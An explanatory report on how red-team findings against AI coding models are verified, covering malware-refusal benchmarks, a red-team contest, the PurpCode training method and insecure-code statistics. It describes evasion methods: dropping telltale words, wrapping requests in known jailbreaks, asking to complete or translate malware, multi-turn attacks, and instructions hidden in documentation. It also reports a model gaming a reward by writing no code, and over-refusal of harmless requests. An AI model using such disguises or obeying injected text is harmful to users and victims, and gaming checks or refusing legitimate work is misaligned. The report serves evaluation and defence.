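# Jailbreaks, Prompt Injection and Insecure Code in AI Coding Models: How Red-Team Findings Are Verified

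## What do red-teamers test in a coding model, and what would prove a finding?

A coding model is a language model that people use to write, complete, repair or review software. Some are specialized models that developers have trained further on source code. Others are general-purpose systems that can also write code, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. The early tools worked as autocomplete, suggesting the rest of a line after a programmer typed part of it. GitHub Copilot began this way in 2021, according to *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

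A coding agent is a coding model with tools that let it read files, run commands and change a whole project without a person typing each step. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models that work on their own for hours or even days.

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. AI developers do this to their own models, and third-party red teams do it from outside the company. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper in favour of public red teaming, describes the main aim as coverage, meaning a view of all the harm a system could do. It also concedes that the discipline has no coherent theory. Without one, two teams can report a "successful attack" and mean quite different things, which is one reason findings need checking.

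### Three different failures

Malicious code is software written to do harm, such as a program that secretly copies a flatmate's photographs. If a user asks for such a program and the model writes it, the model has helped with harm the user intended. Models usually refuse requests this direct, so testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which unblock only a few harmful tasks, to universal ones, which unblock a wide range.

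Insecure code has a legitimate purpose but contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For example, a shop owner might ask a coding model for a web page where customers can look up their orders. The page works, but anyone who changes the order number in the address bar can see a stranger's order, and the shop owner may not notice for years. Security researchers describe such flaws using two public lists, CWE for types of flaw and CVE for individual flaws in actual products.

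Prompt injection happens when someone places instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them although its user never gave them. A programmer asks a coding agent to summarise some documentation. One file contains a line telling AI tools to finish with a pancake recipe, and the summary arrives with a pancake recipe. If the line had named a software package to install, the programmer might now have an attacker's code on the machine. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. (Ji and colleagues call jailbreaking "direct" prompt injection and the hidden kind "indirect", so it pays to check which one a study means.)

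### The layers of protection

Developers start protecting a model during training, by teaching it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing login details. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or outputs and block those they rate as dangerous. Anthropic screens for cyber misuse in two stages, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Legitimate work gets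 caught too, because the same words can be used by a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone patching a system or planning to break into it.

Developers can deal with that ambiguity by basing access on who the user is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a single model that Anthropic released under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 is for everyone and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has some of those safeguards lifted. Infosecurity Magazine reported on a comparable OpenAI scheme in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Approved defenders get GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer screening classifiers, but the model still refuses some of their requests because its trained refusals remain.

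The last layer is monitoring after the fact. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Almost none of this helps against insecure code. The shop owner's request is innocent, so the model has nothing to refuse, and Anthropic lists secure coding and debugging among the uses that its cyber classifiers should allow. Whether the page leaks orders depends on how well the model programs and on its training data. Ji and colleagues note that much of that data comes from public repositories containing known flaws, and that developers have mostly measured whether generated code works, seldom whether it is safe. They cite a 2023 study by Meta in which models with stronger coding skills were more likely to write insecure code. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows that a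 model that codes better doesn't necessarily write safer code.

To resist prompt injection, a model must also separate the user's wishes from text that happens to be in the file. A model could refuse every openly malicious request and still follow a politely worded instruction in someone's documentation. Anthropic's September 2026 results show that one safety score is a poor guide to another. Its new model was the company's most robust yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. But without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the model gave harmless answers to only 94.67% of single harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs, and refusals of malicious coding requests stayed about level, so these figures are not evidence of a new weakness in coding.

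A model can also fail by refusing legitimate requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests far more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The refusal rate on malicious requests therefore proves little on its own, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

### Who does the testing

University researchers mostly have the same access to models as any customer. Ji and colleagues tested two OpenAI models through the company's paid interface and ran three freely downloadable ones on their own machines. Such researchers stand to gain publications and some influence on policy. Many academic papers also have authors from industry. Microsoft Research's *BlueCodeAgent*, a tool that detects malicious requests and vulnerable code, came from researchers at three American universities, the company VirtueAI and Microsoft,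 which sells its own coding assistant.

Security firms often work under contract to the developer. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 for Anthropic and sent it more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts. It is hard to say whether the fee and a possible next contract lead firms to report more problems or fewer, since a firm that finds nothing may look idle and one that embarrasses its client may not be hired again. Readers also get these results from Anthropic's own write-up.

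Government institutes can test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 briefly and, by Anthropic's account, made progress towards a universal jailbreak. An institute has a public mandate and nothing to sell, though it relies on developers for early access.

Contest teams compete for prizes and rank by attacking a system the organisers set up, within a time limit and under fixed rules about what counts as a success. In a bug bounty, a company similarly pays outsiders for flaws it accepts as real. Testers spent over 1,000 hours on Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak.

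Independent hackers usually have an ordinary account and no agreement with anyone. A striking result earns them reputation and sometimes a bounty. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, says that many jailbreaks go straight to social media. Some of the study's authors work at Google or at Hugging Face, which hosts models. One reason for the public posts is that many researchers did not know where to send a report. Soon after Fable 5 launched, one public claim about it led to a dispute over whether the result was a jailbreak, which SecurityWeek covered in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

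Developers have the most to lose from a finding because they sell the model. They also have the best evidence, since their logs record which system produced the response.

### Five questions for a verifier

Anyone who wants to check a finding, whoever made it, has to answer these:

1. Did the named model and version produce the output?
2. Does the output do what the finder claims?
3. How often does it happen?
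4. Could other models or public sources supply the same thing?
5. How serious is it?

It can be hard to establish which model produced an output, because the name on the screen may belong to a different model. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in its place and the user saw a notice. OpenAI rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, and according to its *Cyber Safety* page, a notice of this appeared at first only in a test version of one tool. Even the correct name can be too vague, since OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels of access, each with different safeguards. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, but most reporting forms had a dedicated field only for the model's name.

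Testers also have to check the output itself, because a script that looks malicious may crash on its first line. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, and all three make errors. For insecure code, the judge often relies on static analysis, which searches code for known patterns of flaws without running it. In an exploit test, the tester runs the program and attacks it to see whether the flaw is usable. BlueCodeAgent added a similar step because models that review code tend to call safe code unsafe. It runs the suspect code in a sealed environment and checks whether the predicted flaw appears.

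Red-team findings can change a lot when someone reviews the transcripts. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that one was a permitted repair job and that six of the other ten sessions had produced no working exploit. The remaining four produced an exploit only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic was judging its own product, so an outsider would want to see the transcripts too.

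Red-teamers usually measure how often an attack works by its success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as having made the model fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often compare rates that measure different things. For example, one team may count single tries while another makes many tries per request and counts the best one. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. The same model could therefore have a success rate of 2% when single tries are counted and about 87% when the best of 100 is counted.

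A test's result can also depend on the model's settings. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of a model's answers to 100 harmful requests, the average success rate for a single try hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the odds for individual requests spread out a great deal. Ji and colleagues note that a developer can update a model or its filters between tests. Other people trying to replicate a finding therefore need the date and settings of the original test as well as the prompt.

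The fourth question is about capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the gain would have been large. Finding it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. Testing for capability gain takes only a search engine and the same request to a few older models. The test fits malicious code best. For insecure code, it is more useful to compare how often other models or human programmers introduce the same vulnerability.

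What makes a finding serious depends on the kind of failure. The severity of a jailbreak depends on how many harmful tasks it unblocks and how easily others could find and use it, and developers have begun to draft severity scales with similar criteria. An insecure web page is a bigger problem if it leaks card details than if it leaks order numbers. The damage from prompt injection depends on what the agent has permission to do. Ji and colleagues note that broad permissions make these tools more useful but also more attractive to attackers.

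### A screenshot, checked

Someone might post a screenshot of a chat window that shows a new coding model's name above a script, and claim in the caption that the model wrote a program to steal saved passwords.

The picture alone is not enough to answer any of the five questions. It could be forged, or a fallback model could have written the script. If the poster shares the full conversation and the developer confirms from its logs that the named model answered, in the public version with all safeguards on, then the claim passes the test of origin.

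A security firm now runs the script on an isolated machine stocked with dummy passwords, and it copies them as advertised. The claim passes again. (Had the script crashed, the post would still have shown a model willing to try, which is a finding about refusals and a much weaker one about danger.)

Next the firm sends the same request 200 times in fresh conversations and gets a working script three times. That is a rate of 1.5%, though with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%. It would be misleading to summarize this result as "the model writes password stealers" or as "the model almost always refuses". The second summary is misleading because, at a rate of 1.5%, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 78% chance of getting at least one working script.

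An older free model writes an equivalent script at the first request, and a near copy has been on a public code-sharing site for years, so an attacker gains almost nothing. The finding is minor unless the same trick also unblocks harder tasks. The poster was right about what the model did, and the developer needs to fix the gap in its refusals, but the poster was wrong to imply that the model had put anyone in new danger.

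The verdict would change if the logs showed that the fallback model wrote the script, and if no other model or public source could supply an equivalent. The caption would be false because it names the wrong model, but the danger would be greater than in the first version of the story. A verifier who stopped at the first question would miss that danger.

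## How often do coding models write malicious code?

To measure how often a model writes malicious code, researchers use a refusal benchmark, a fixed list of requests for harmful software. They send the list to several models and count how many requests each model refuses. A screenshot of one password stealer doesn't show how often a model writes such code.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public lists of malicious coding requests, released from 2023 to 2025. Young and Moody, who work at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and have released a list of their own, declined to average the results because the lists differ too much for a combined refusal rate to mean anything. The lists range from 100 to 12,662 requests, and some state the malicious purpose openly while others hide it. Their caution looks justified, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5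 refused 87.5% of the requests on one 2024 list and about 18% of those on another.

### Building the list

In *RMCBench*, Chinese researchers Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) made an early list of types of malicious code from real malware. They searched GitHub for malicious programs and kept 392 projects with at least 200 stars. GPT-3.5 summarised what the programs did, and two of the researchers checked the summaries, removed irrelevant ones and merged duplicates. They sorted the results into 11 types, most of them from Microsoft's malware classification, such as worms, spyware and ransomware. They added network attacks as a separate type because they kept finding them. Two members of the team work at Tencent, which develops language models, and a Tencent programme paid for part of the research.

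Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether models recognise malware by its name or by what it does, so they varied the wording across 473 requests. In 80, they named the malicious program or behaviour. In another 102, they described what the program should do and avoided all 83 words on a list of telltale terms. In 100 more, they wrapped descriptions of this sort in publicly known jailbreaks. The other 191 requests already contained malware, and the model had to fill in a missing part or translate the program into another programming language.

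*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a format closer to a programmer's daily work. Each of its 160 malware requests, 20 in each of eight categories, is the opening of a Python function with a comment describing in detail what the function should do. GPT-4 drafted the requests from real malware samples, and the researchers checked each batch by hand. Funders included US science, defence and space agencies, the Sloan Foundation, Meta and eBay, and one of the researchers was at Microsoft Research.

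*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) directly compares plain and disguised versions of the same requests, using a benchmark called MalwareBench. The team wrote 320 requests by hand, covering 29 kinds of malicious function, and applied 11 jailbreak methods to each, producing 3,520 disguised requests. Most of the team belongs to the research institute of China Telecom, the state-owned phone company.

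Responses are hard to score because a model can refuse part of a request, or agree and then produce useless code. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 classify every response as a refusal, harmful or unclear. A response that declined the malicious part but offered harmless code, or advice on how to write lawful code, counted as a refusal. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 score each response from 0, for a direct refusal, to 5, for code with everything the comment described. They also checked whether the code ran and whether antivirus products flagged it. Li and colleagues recorded refusals separately from quality, which they graded from 1, for irrelevant output, to 4, for fully realised malicious code. All three teams relied on language models as judges, and these judges make errors.

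### Refusal rates, plain and disguised

Chen and colleagues tested 11 models released between 2022 and 2024. On average the models refused 28.71% of the requests. GPT-4 refused 35.73%, and the most cautious model, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, refused 48.84%. The form of the request made a large difference:

| Form of request | Number of requests | Average refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
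| Names the malware openly | 80 | 60.80% |
| Describes only what it does | 102 | 28.43% |
| Description inside a known jailbreak | 100 | 36.18% |
| Complete a malicious program | 100 | 15.36% |
| Translate a malicious program | 91 | 7.29% |

Leaving out the telltale words cut the average refusal rate by more than half, so these models were leaning heavily on vocabulary.

The jailbreak row is odd because models refused more often with a jailbreak than without one. The jailbreaks came from a public website, and most were written for ChatGPT. They worked well on GPT-3.5, whose refusal rate fell from 22.55% to 4%, but GPT-4's rate rose from 35.29% to 56%, and the rates of five other models also rose. A well-known jailbreak can evidently help a model recognize a harmful request. Similarly, some agents rejected more requests to run dangerous code when Guo and colleagues added a persuasive opening.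 An average over old jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how a model would respond to a new one.

Li and colleagues found the more expected pattern. Across 29 models, they report average refusal rates of 60.93% for plain requests and 39.92% for disguised ones. The size of that 21-point drop is uncertain. The paper's detailed results average 49.65% for disguised requests, which would make the drop about 11 points. They include plain-request figures for only 12 of the models, so the two headline averages may not cover the same set of models.

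In RedCode, the differences between models were much larger than either of these effects. Claude Opus refused 98.9% of the malware requests, while DeepSeek Coder refused 11.3%. Guo and colleagues also turned each of the nine models into a simple agent that could compile its code, see the judge's score and comments, and try again. All nine refused less often as agents, and Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell from 23.1% to zero. Some of this drop may come from the extra attempts rather than the tools, because a model that refuses at first gets another chance to comply.

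A buyer comparing how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refuse malicious requests would reach opposite conclusions depending on which benchmark they consulted. On RMCBench, GPT-4 refused about twice as often as GPT-3.5, but on RedCode, GPT-3.5 refused 87.5% of requests and GPT-4 only 13.8%. The two teams may have used different versions of the models.

Neither plain English nor code is always the riskier format for a request. Guo and colleagues observed that models that refuse plain-English requests for malware often accept the same request written as an unfinished function. But in a separate set of 4,050 tests, they asked agents to run dangerous operations, such as deleting a system file, and the agents refused less often when the operation was described in English than when they were given the code. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents are less able to recognize the danger when they still have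 to turn the description into code.

Results also depend on what the request asks for. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished test, in which 13 coding models nearly always refused to explain malicious techniques but were more willing to write matching programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. If that result holds up, a model will look safer on a list with many requests for explanations than on a list that asks only for code.

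All the models in these three benchmarks are now old. The newest in RMCBench is Llama 3, from 2024, and the newest in MalwareBench are OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. The most recent of the 13 lists that Young and Moody reviewed appeared in October 2025, so the studies that introduced the lists couldn't have included any model from 2026. For 2026 models, the clearest figures are the developers' own, such as OpenAI's refusal rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose those tests, so the figures can't be compared with the ones from 2024. But the rates for the two OpenAI models differ by more than 30 points, so a rate measured on GPT-4 may not apply to models on sale today.

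### What a non-refusal is worth

Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% overestimates how often models give dangerous responses. On RMCBench, it would give 71%, which is far too high.

Some of the remaining responses are useless. Chen and colleagues checked 269 responses by hand to see how well GPT-4 had classified them. Of the 195 it had labelled harmful, they judged 27 to be unclear, and some of these contained only fragments of malicious code that meant little on their own. GPT-4 was much better at identifying refusals, so they based their headline figure on refusals alone. That is a sensible way to measure willingness, but it doesn't show how much of the other output would work.

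RedCode found that GPT-4o refused more requests for malicious code than DeepSeek Coder (19.4% against 11.3%), but its malicious code was also more accurate (a score of 69.4 against 49.4). Refusal rate alone would therefore make GPT-4o look like the safer model. Across the nine models, those that were better at ordinary programming tended to score higher for malware (a correlation of about 0.45). Claude Opus was an exception, since it could program well but refused nearly everything.

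Guo and colleagues submitted the code to VirusTotal, an online service that checks files with many antivirus products. The highest detection rate, for GPT-4 as an agent, was 5.6%. They conclude that model-written malware still fell well short of malware written by people. The low rate could also mean that the scanners missed working malware, because antivirus products are best at recognising programs they have seen before and may miss a harmful script that a model has just written.

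Running the code is a more direct test. Young and Moody describe JAWS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents accepted 61% of the malicious requests made in text alone, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. On this evidence, counting acceptances would overstate the amount of working malware by more than a factor of two.

Refusal rates also don't measure how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. Chen and colleagues took their requests from popular public projects, so anyone who wants those programs can download them. For the completion and translation tasks, the attacker must already have the malware, and the code missing in the completion task averaged 3.8 lines. Translating a virus from C into Python may be of some use to a criminal, but a refusal rate of 7.29% on that task isn't evidence that models were supplying new malware.

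A refusal rate doesn't capture every danger. An attacker can ask again, and one success may be enough. A model can also produce harmful code for a user who asked for nothing harmful. Young and Moody summarise a 2025 study called Scam2Prompt, in which ordinary-looking requests from developers led models to write code containing links to scam websites. Across seven models from 2025, the rate ranged from 12.7% to 43.8%. The study kept only requests that had reliably triggered the problem in all four of the 2024 models it started with, so the rate in everyday programming is probably far lower. Better refusals wouldn't prevent this problem, since the requests give the model no reason to refuse.

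### Live attackers: the Amazon Nova AI Challenge

A fixed list also can't adapt when a model refuses, as a real attacker would. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest meant to capture this. Ten university teams took part from November 2024, five building automated red-teaming bots and five building coding assistants meant to withstand them. Amazon, which sells AI models and coding tools, sponsored the contest and employs the organisers who wrote the paper.

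Under Amazon's rules, the contest aimed to stop models from helping to write malicious code and from writing code with security flaws. An overall win therefore doesn't show how well a team did on either problem.

All the defenders started from the same coding model, which Amazon had built for the contest. This made the comparison between defences fairer than most, because no team could win simply by having a stronger model. The model had 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which made it small even in 2025. A defence that works on a model of this size may not work equally well on a much larger one. The ACTION Institute, a research group with two members on one of the defending teams, emphasises that the attacks were live conversations of several turns, not single prompts.

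*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), by a University of Illinois team that entered as defenders, describes the rules of the three tournaments. In each one, an attacking team could hold 200 conversations with a defender's model to look for weaknesses, then submit up to 200 new conversations as its attack. Each conversation could last at most five turns. Attackers tried to draw out a response that failed a safety check, either because it contained vulnerable code or because it helped with malicious activity. *PurpCode* names Amazon's static analysis tool CodeGuru as the check for vulnerable code.

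Automated checks can reward attacks that fool the checker instead of the model. The Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals added human judges, and a member of the runner-up team said they helped make up for the limits of the automated evaluation, in Czech Technical University's *CTU's Team AlquistCoder Places Second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge Finals*.

A contest like this has to take usefulness into account, or no model could beat one that refused everything. Amazon supplied 624 conversations about basic security knowledge, and the Illinois team used them to check that its model still answered such questions. It is harder to tell how much usefulness counted towards the final ranking, because Amazon hadn't released detailed scores when the Czech team gave its interview.

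Czech Technical University's *Team AlquistCoder Advances to the Finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge* reports that four defending teams and four attacking teams reached the finals. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) reported that the Illinois team, PurpCorn-PLAN, won the defending track and Purdue University's PurCL won the attacking track. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how often the attacks worked or how close the result was.

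Both winners also published test sets that are among Young and Moody's 13. Purdue reported that its set, ASTRA, had a success rate above 50% in getting commercial systems to produce insecure code. The Illinois set, MOCHA, spreads a malicious goal over several innocent-looking requests. Models from the big commercial developers rejected between 13% and 54.5% of its requests on average. Further training on examples from the set raised rejection rates on outside tests by up to 32.4%.

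The contest returned in 2026 with ten teams, including both previous champions, according to the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*. This time Amazon had the defenders build assistants that can modify and extend whole web applications, which is closer to how people now use coding agents.

### How PurpCode trains a model to be careful

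The Illinois team's defence, PurpCode, has the model reason about security rules before it answers, so that it can apply them to requests it has never seen. OpenAI had earlier used the same approach, which it called deliberative alignment, for general safety. Liu and colleagues adapted it to code and published the training method, data and test tools.

The researchers collected about 7,300 pieces of code that an analyser had confirmed were vulnerable, and used another model to turn them into 69,000 requests likely to produce similar flaws. They gathered another 24,000 requests for help with malicious activity from real conversations and earlier safety datasets. They then made disguised versions of some requests from both sets.

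The first training stage is rule learning. For each request, the model being trained is given a set of rules and writes eight candidate answers. Some rules require it to work out what the user wants, go through a checklist, then decide whether to help, help with the safe part or refuse. Others list what is and isn't allowed, and explicitly permit explanations of security concepts. The rest are hints about the particular flaw that the request might lead to. The CWE catalogue has 943 entries, too many to show the model each time, so it sees only the relevant ones. For example, if the request is to load a YAML settings file, the hint is to use the loading function that won't execute commands hidden in the file.

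Automatic checks then discard the bad candidates. CodeGuru checks for vulnerabilities, a language model checks for answers that assist malicious activity, and test programs check whether ordinary code works. Liu and colleagues keep one passing answer per request, if there is one, and train the model to reproduce that answer and the reasoning behind it. During training the model gets only a short reminder of the guidelines, so it has to learn to recall the specific rules. This stage used about 32,000 requests, more than a third of which were ordinary programming tasks or questions about security.

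The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 143,000 requests, in which the model tried many answers and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer normally scored 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues noticed that the model could exploit this when asked to write secure code, because an answer with no code never contains a vulnerability. For these tasks, they gave 1 only to answers that contained secure code. A refusal scored 0.8 because they considered it better than vulnerable code.

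The 0.8 may look too generous to discourage refusals. But what counts in this kind of training is how an answer compares with the model's other answers to the same request. If an answer scores $r$, and the scores of the whole group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer's advantage is

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

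Training encourages a refusal that scores 0.8 while the model is bad at the task, but discourages it once the model is good. Suppose the model gives four answers to an ordinary request: one secure program, one refusal and two vulnerable programs. They score 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.45. The refusal has an advantage of about +0.8, so training encourages it almost as much as the secure program, which has an advantage of +1.2. Suppose the model later improves and gives three secure programs and one refusal. The mean is now 0.95 and the refusal has an advantage of about −1.7, so training strongly discourages it. If a refusal scored 1, all four answers in the second group would tie and the model would learn nothing from them.

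Ties are also a practical problem, because a request that the model always passes or always fails gives zero advantage and wastes computing time. Liu and colleagues compensate by fetching extra requests. If they want $n$ useful requests in the next batch and a fraction $l$ of the last batch was useful, they fetch $n/l$. For example, if half of the last batch was wasted, they fetch $2n$.

### PurpCode's safety scores

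The main published scores are for a 32-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, not the 8-billion-parameter model that won the contest. Liu and colleagues compared the larger model with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o4-mini, two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025. Every model received the same written safety instructions.

PurpCode responded safely to 99.2% of 1,000 requests for cyberattack help from a Meta benchmark. The other models scored between 96.8% and 99.7%, so this test could no longer distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues replaced Meta's judge with their own because the original counted harmless explanations as help with an attack. Their judge was probably fairer, but their scores can't be compared with anyone else's on the same benchmark.

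The PurpCode paper also reused 1,000 attack conversations from the final tournament. PurpCode gave no help with malicious activity in 98.2% of them, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet 4 and 96.4% for o4-mini. The attackers had aimed these conversations at the smaller version of PurpCode, so the test was, if anything, biased against PurpCode.

The training seems to have contributed little to these scores. Liu and colleagues tested each stage separately in a controlled comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any of their training, the model already gave safe responses to 96.1% of the contest conversations and 99.1% of Meta's requests. After both stages, the figures were 96.8% and 96.2%. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline on Meta's test to chance.

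The models differed more on disguised requests. Against one automated jailbreak method, PurpCode gave safe responses 95.7% of the time, compared with only 14.1% for the similarly sized Qwen3 model. PurpCode did worse on attacks spread over several turns, giving safe responses 87.8% of the time, while Sonnet 4 did so 95.1% of the time. A likely reason, which Liu and colleagues mention, is that their reinforcement learning covered only single requests.

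The largest gains were in writing secure code. On the contest conversations, 77.6% of PurpCode's responses passed CodeGuru's check, compared with 57.3% for Sonnet 4, the next best. However, CodeGuru also supplied the reward during training, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that tool. A benchmark that uses a different analyser, GitHub's CodeQL, is better evidence. PurpCode scored 94.8% on it, compared with 78.1% for its nearest rival. The improvement was much smaller on a third test, which also runs the programs to see whether they work. There, the 14-billion-parameter model went from 48% to 52%, while an earlier defence called ProSec reached 56%.

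### The cost of refusing too much

Safety scores alone don't measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests. A programmer whose assistant keeps refusing them will probably switch to another, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

Liu and colleagues measured how often models answer harmless requests, using four sets of them. One set, from Meta, has 750 requests that sound like cyberattacks but aren't. The 32-billion-parameter PurpCode answered 92.7% of these, compared with 96.1% for Sonnet 4, 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77.5% for the smaller Qwen3 model. On two sets unrelated to security, PurpCode answered 98% and 98.6%, the highest rates of any model in the comparison.

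The team built the fourth set, XSCode, itself. A model generated about 5,000 harmless coding requests containing alarming security terms. After automatic filtering, six graduate students spent a combined 24 hours choosing the best 589. PurpCode scored 93.5%, and the others scored between 84.7% and 87.6%. A model passes only if it answers the request and CodeGuru flags no security problems in its code, so PurpCode's lead reflects both abilities.

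The 14-billion-parameter comparison shows what the cost can look like when it gets out of hand. It included SafeCoder, an older method that trains a model on pairs of secure and insecure programs:

| Test, with the share passed | Starting model | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure code, by CodeQL's check | 39.6% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| No malicious help in contest attacks | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
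| Answers harmless security requests | 90.1% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
| Answers harmless general requests (XSTest) | 86.8% | 23.2% | 96.8% |
| Solves programming tasks (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.4% |

SafeCoder and PurpCode are practically tied on the first two rows, but the SafeCoder model answered only about a quarter of the harmless requests and lost much of its ability to program. Publishing only the safety rows would have made it look like one of the best assistants despite these failures.

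After rule learning, the 32-billion-parameter version of PurpCode refused far more of Meta's harmless security requests than the model it started from. Only reinforcement learning brought the refusal rate back down.

Even a careful test of wrong refusals depends on someone's view of what is harmless. Liu and colleagues illustrate PurpCode's reasoning with a user who asks for a short program to send an email and adds that it should ignore security. The model refuses because of that instruction. A programmer writing a throwaway demonstration might reasonably call that a wrong refusal and prefer a secure program or a warning.

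## How often is ordinary AI-written code insecure?

Most people ask coding models for harmless things, such as a login page or a script that sorts invoices, and seldom mention security. Researchers who test the resulting code have published insecurity rates from below 1% to about 75%. Differences between models explain only part of that range, and much of the rest comes from which tasks the researchers chose and how they counted failures.

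### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in software, has tested models on the same 80 tasks since July 2025. In the summer 2026 results, models introduced a known type of vulnerability in about 44% of the tasks (Veracode, *GenAI Code Security Report*, 2026).

Each task is a single function with a piece missing and a comment describing what the missing piece should do. The model has to fill the gap, with no other context and no mention of security. There are five tasks for each pairing of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) with four types of flaw:

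| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Answers without the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak cryptography | The program uses an outdated algorithm that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection | The program pastes a user's text into a database command, so the user can change the command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | The program puts a user's text into a web page unfiltered, so a browser may run it as code | 15% |
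| Log injection | The program writes a user's text into its log unfiltered, so the user can forge entries | 12% |

The 44% therefore combines two very different results. Models would fail about 15% of the time on weak cryptography and SQL injection alone, and about 86% of the time on the other two types.

Veracode attributes the split to how much context a model needs. The safe way to build a database command is the same wherever the data comes from, so a model can learn to use it every time. To prevent log injection, the model has to determine whether a variable holds text from a user, which it can't do from one isolated function. A human programmer couldn't either, although a careful one might filter the text just in case. The low scores are therefore partly due to the test's design.

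Veracode tested the code with its own static analysis product. It chose flaws that the product detects accurately, so that nobody would need to review the results by hand, and it chose tasks that could be solved either securely or insecurely. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but they make the 80 tasks a poor sample of everyday programming, so the result does not mean that 44% of AI-written programs are insecure.

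Veracode also didn't check whether the code did its job, so a model could pass a database task by leaving out the database command. The testers checked a small subset by hand and found that this was extremely rare.

The 11 models from summer 2026 scored between 50% and 68%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the top. Nearly all of their code compiled. Across the series, Java was the weakest language, with 30% of answers free of the flaw, compared with 57% to 63% for the other three. Veracode has a commercial interest in these results, because customers who worry about AI-written code are more likely to buy a scanner.

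### The October 2026 update

In October 2026, Veracode announced in its *Product Announcements* that the average pass rate had risen from 56% to 62%, its first clear improvement. Ten models scored above 60%, up from four in the summer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place.

The blogger Jeroen Vonk checked the arithmetic and couldn't make it add up. As Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out, Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so newer and stronger models may have raised the average without any single model getting safer. The results by type of flaw had also barely moved. Cross-site scripting went from 15% to 18%, the other three stayed flat, and the four together averaged only 50.4%, well below the headline of 62%. (Vonk builds his site with Opus 5.5, and mentions this as a reason to read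 the report closely.)

A likely explanation is that the headline covers only the newest models, while the breakdowns cover every model since the series began. The July report has the same mismatch. General-purpose models averaged 52% and coding-specialised ones 51%, yet the headline was 56%. If all three figures described the same models, the overall average would have to lie between the other two. The 56% matches the average of the 11 summer scores, while the full series includes more than 100 models.

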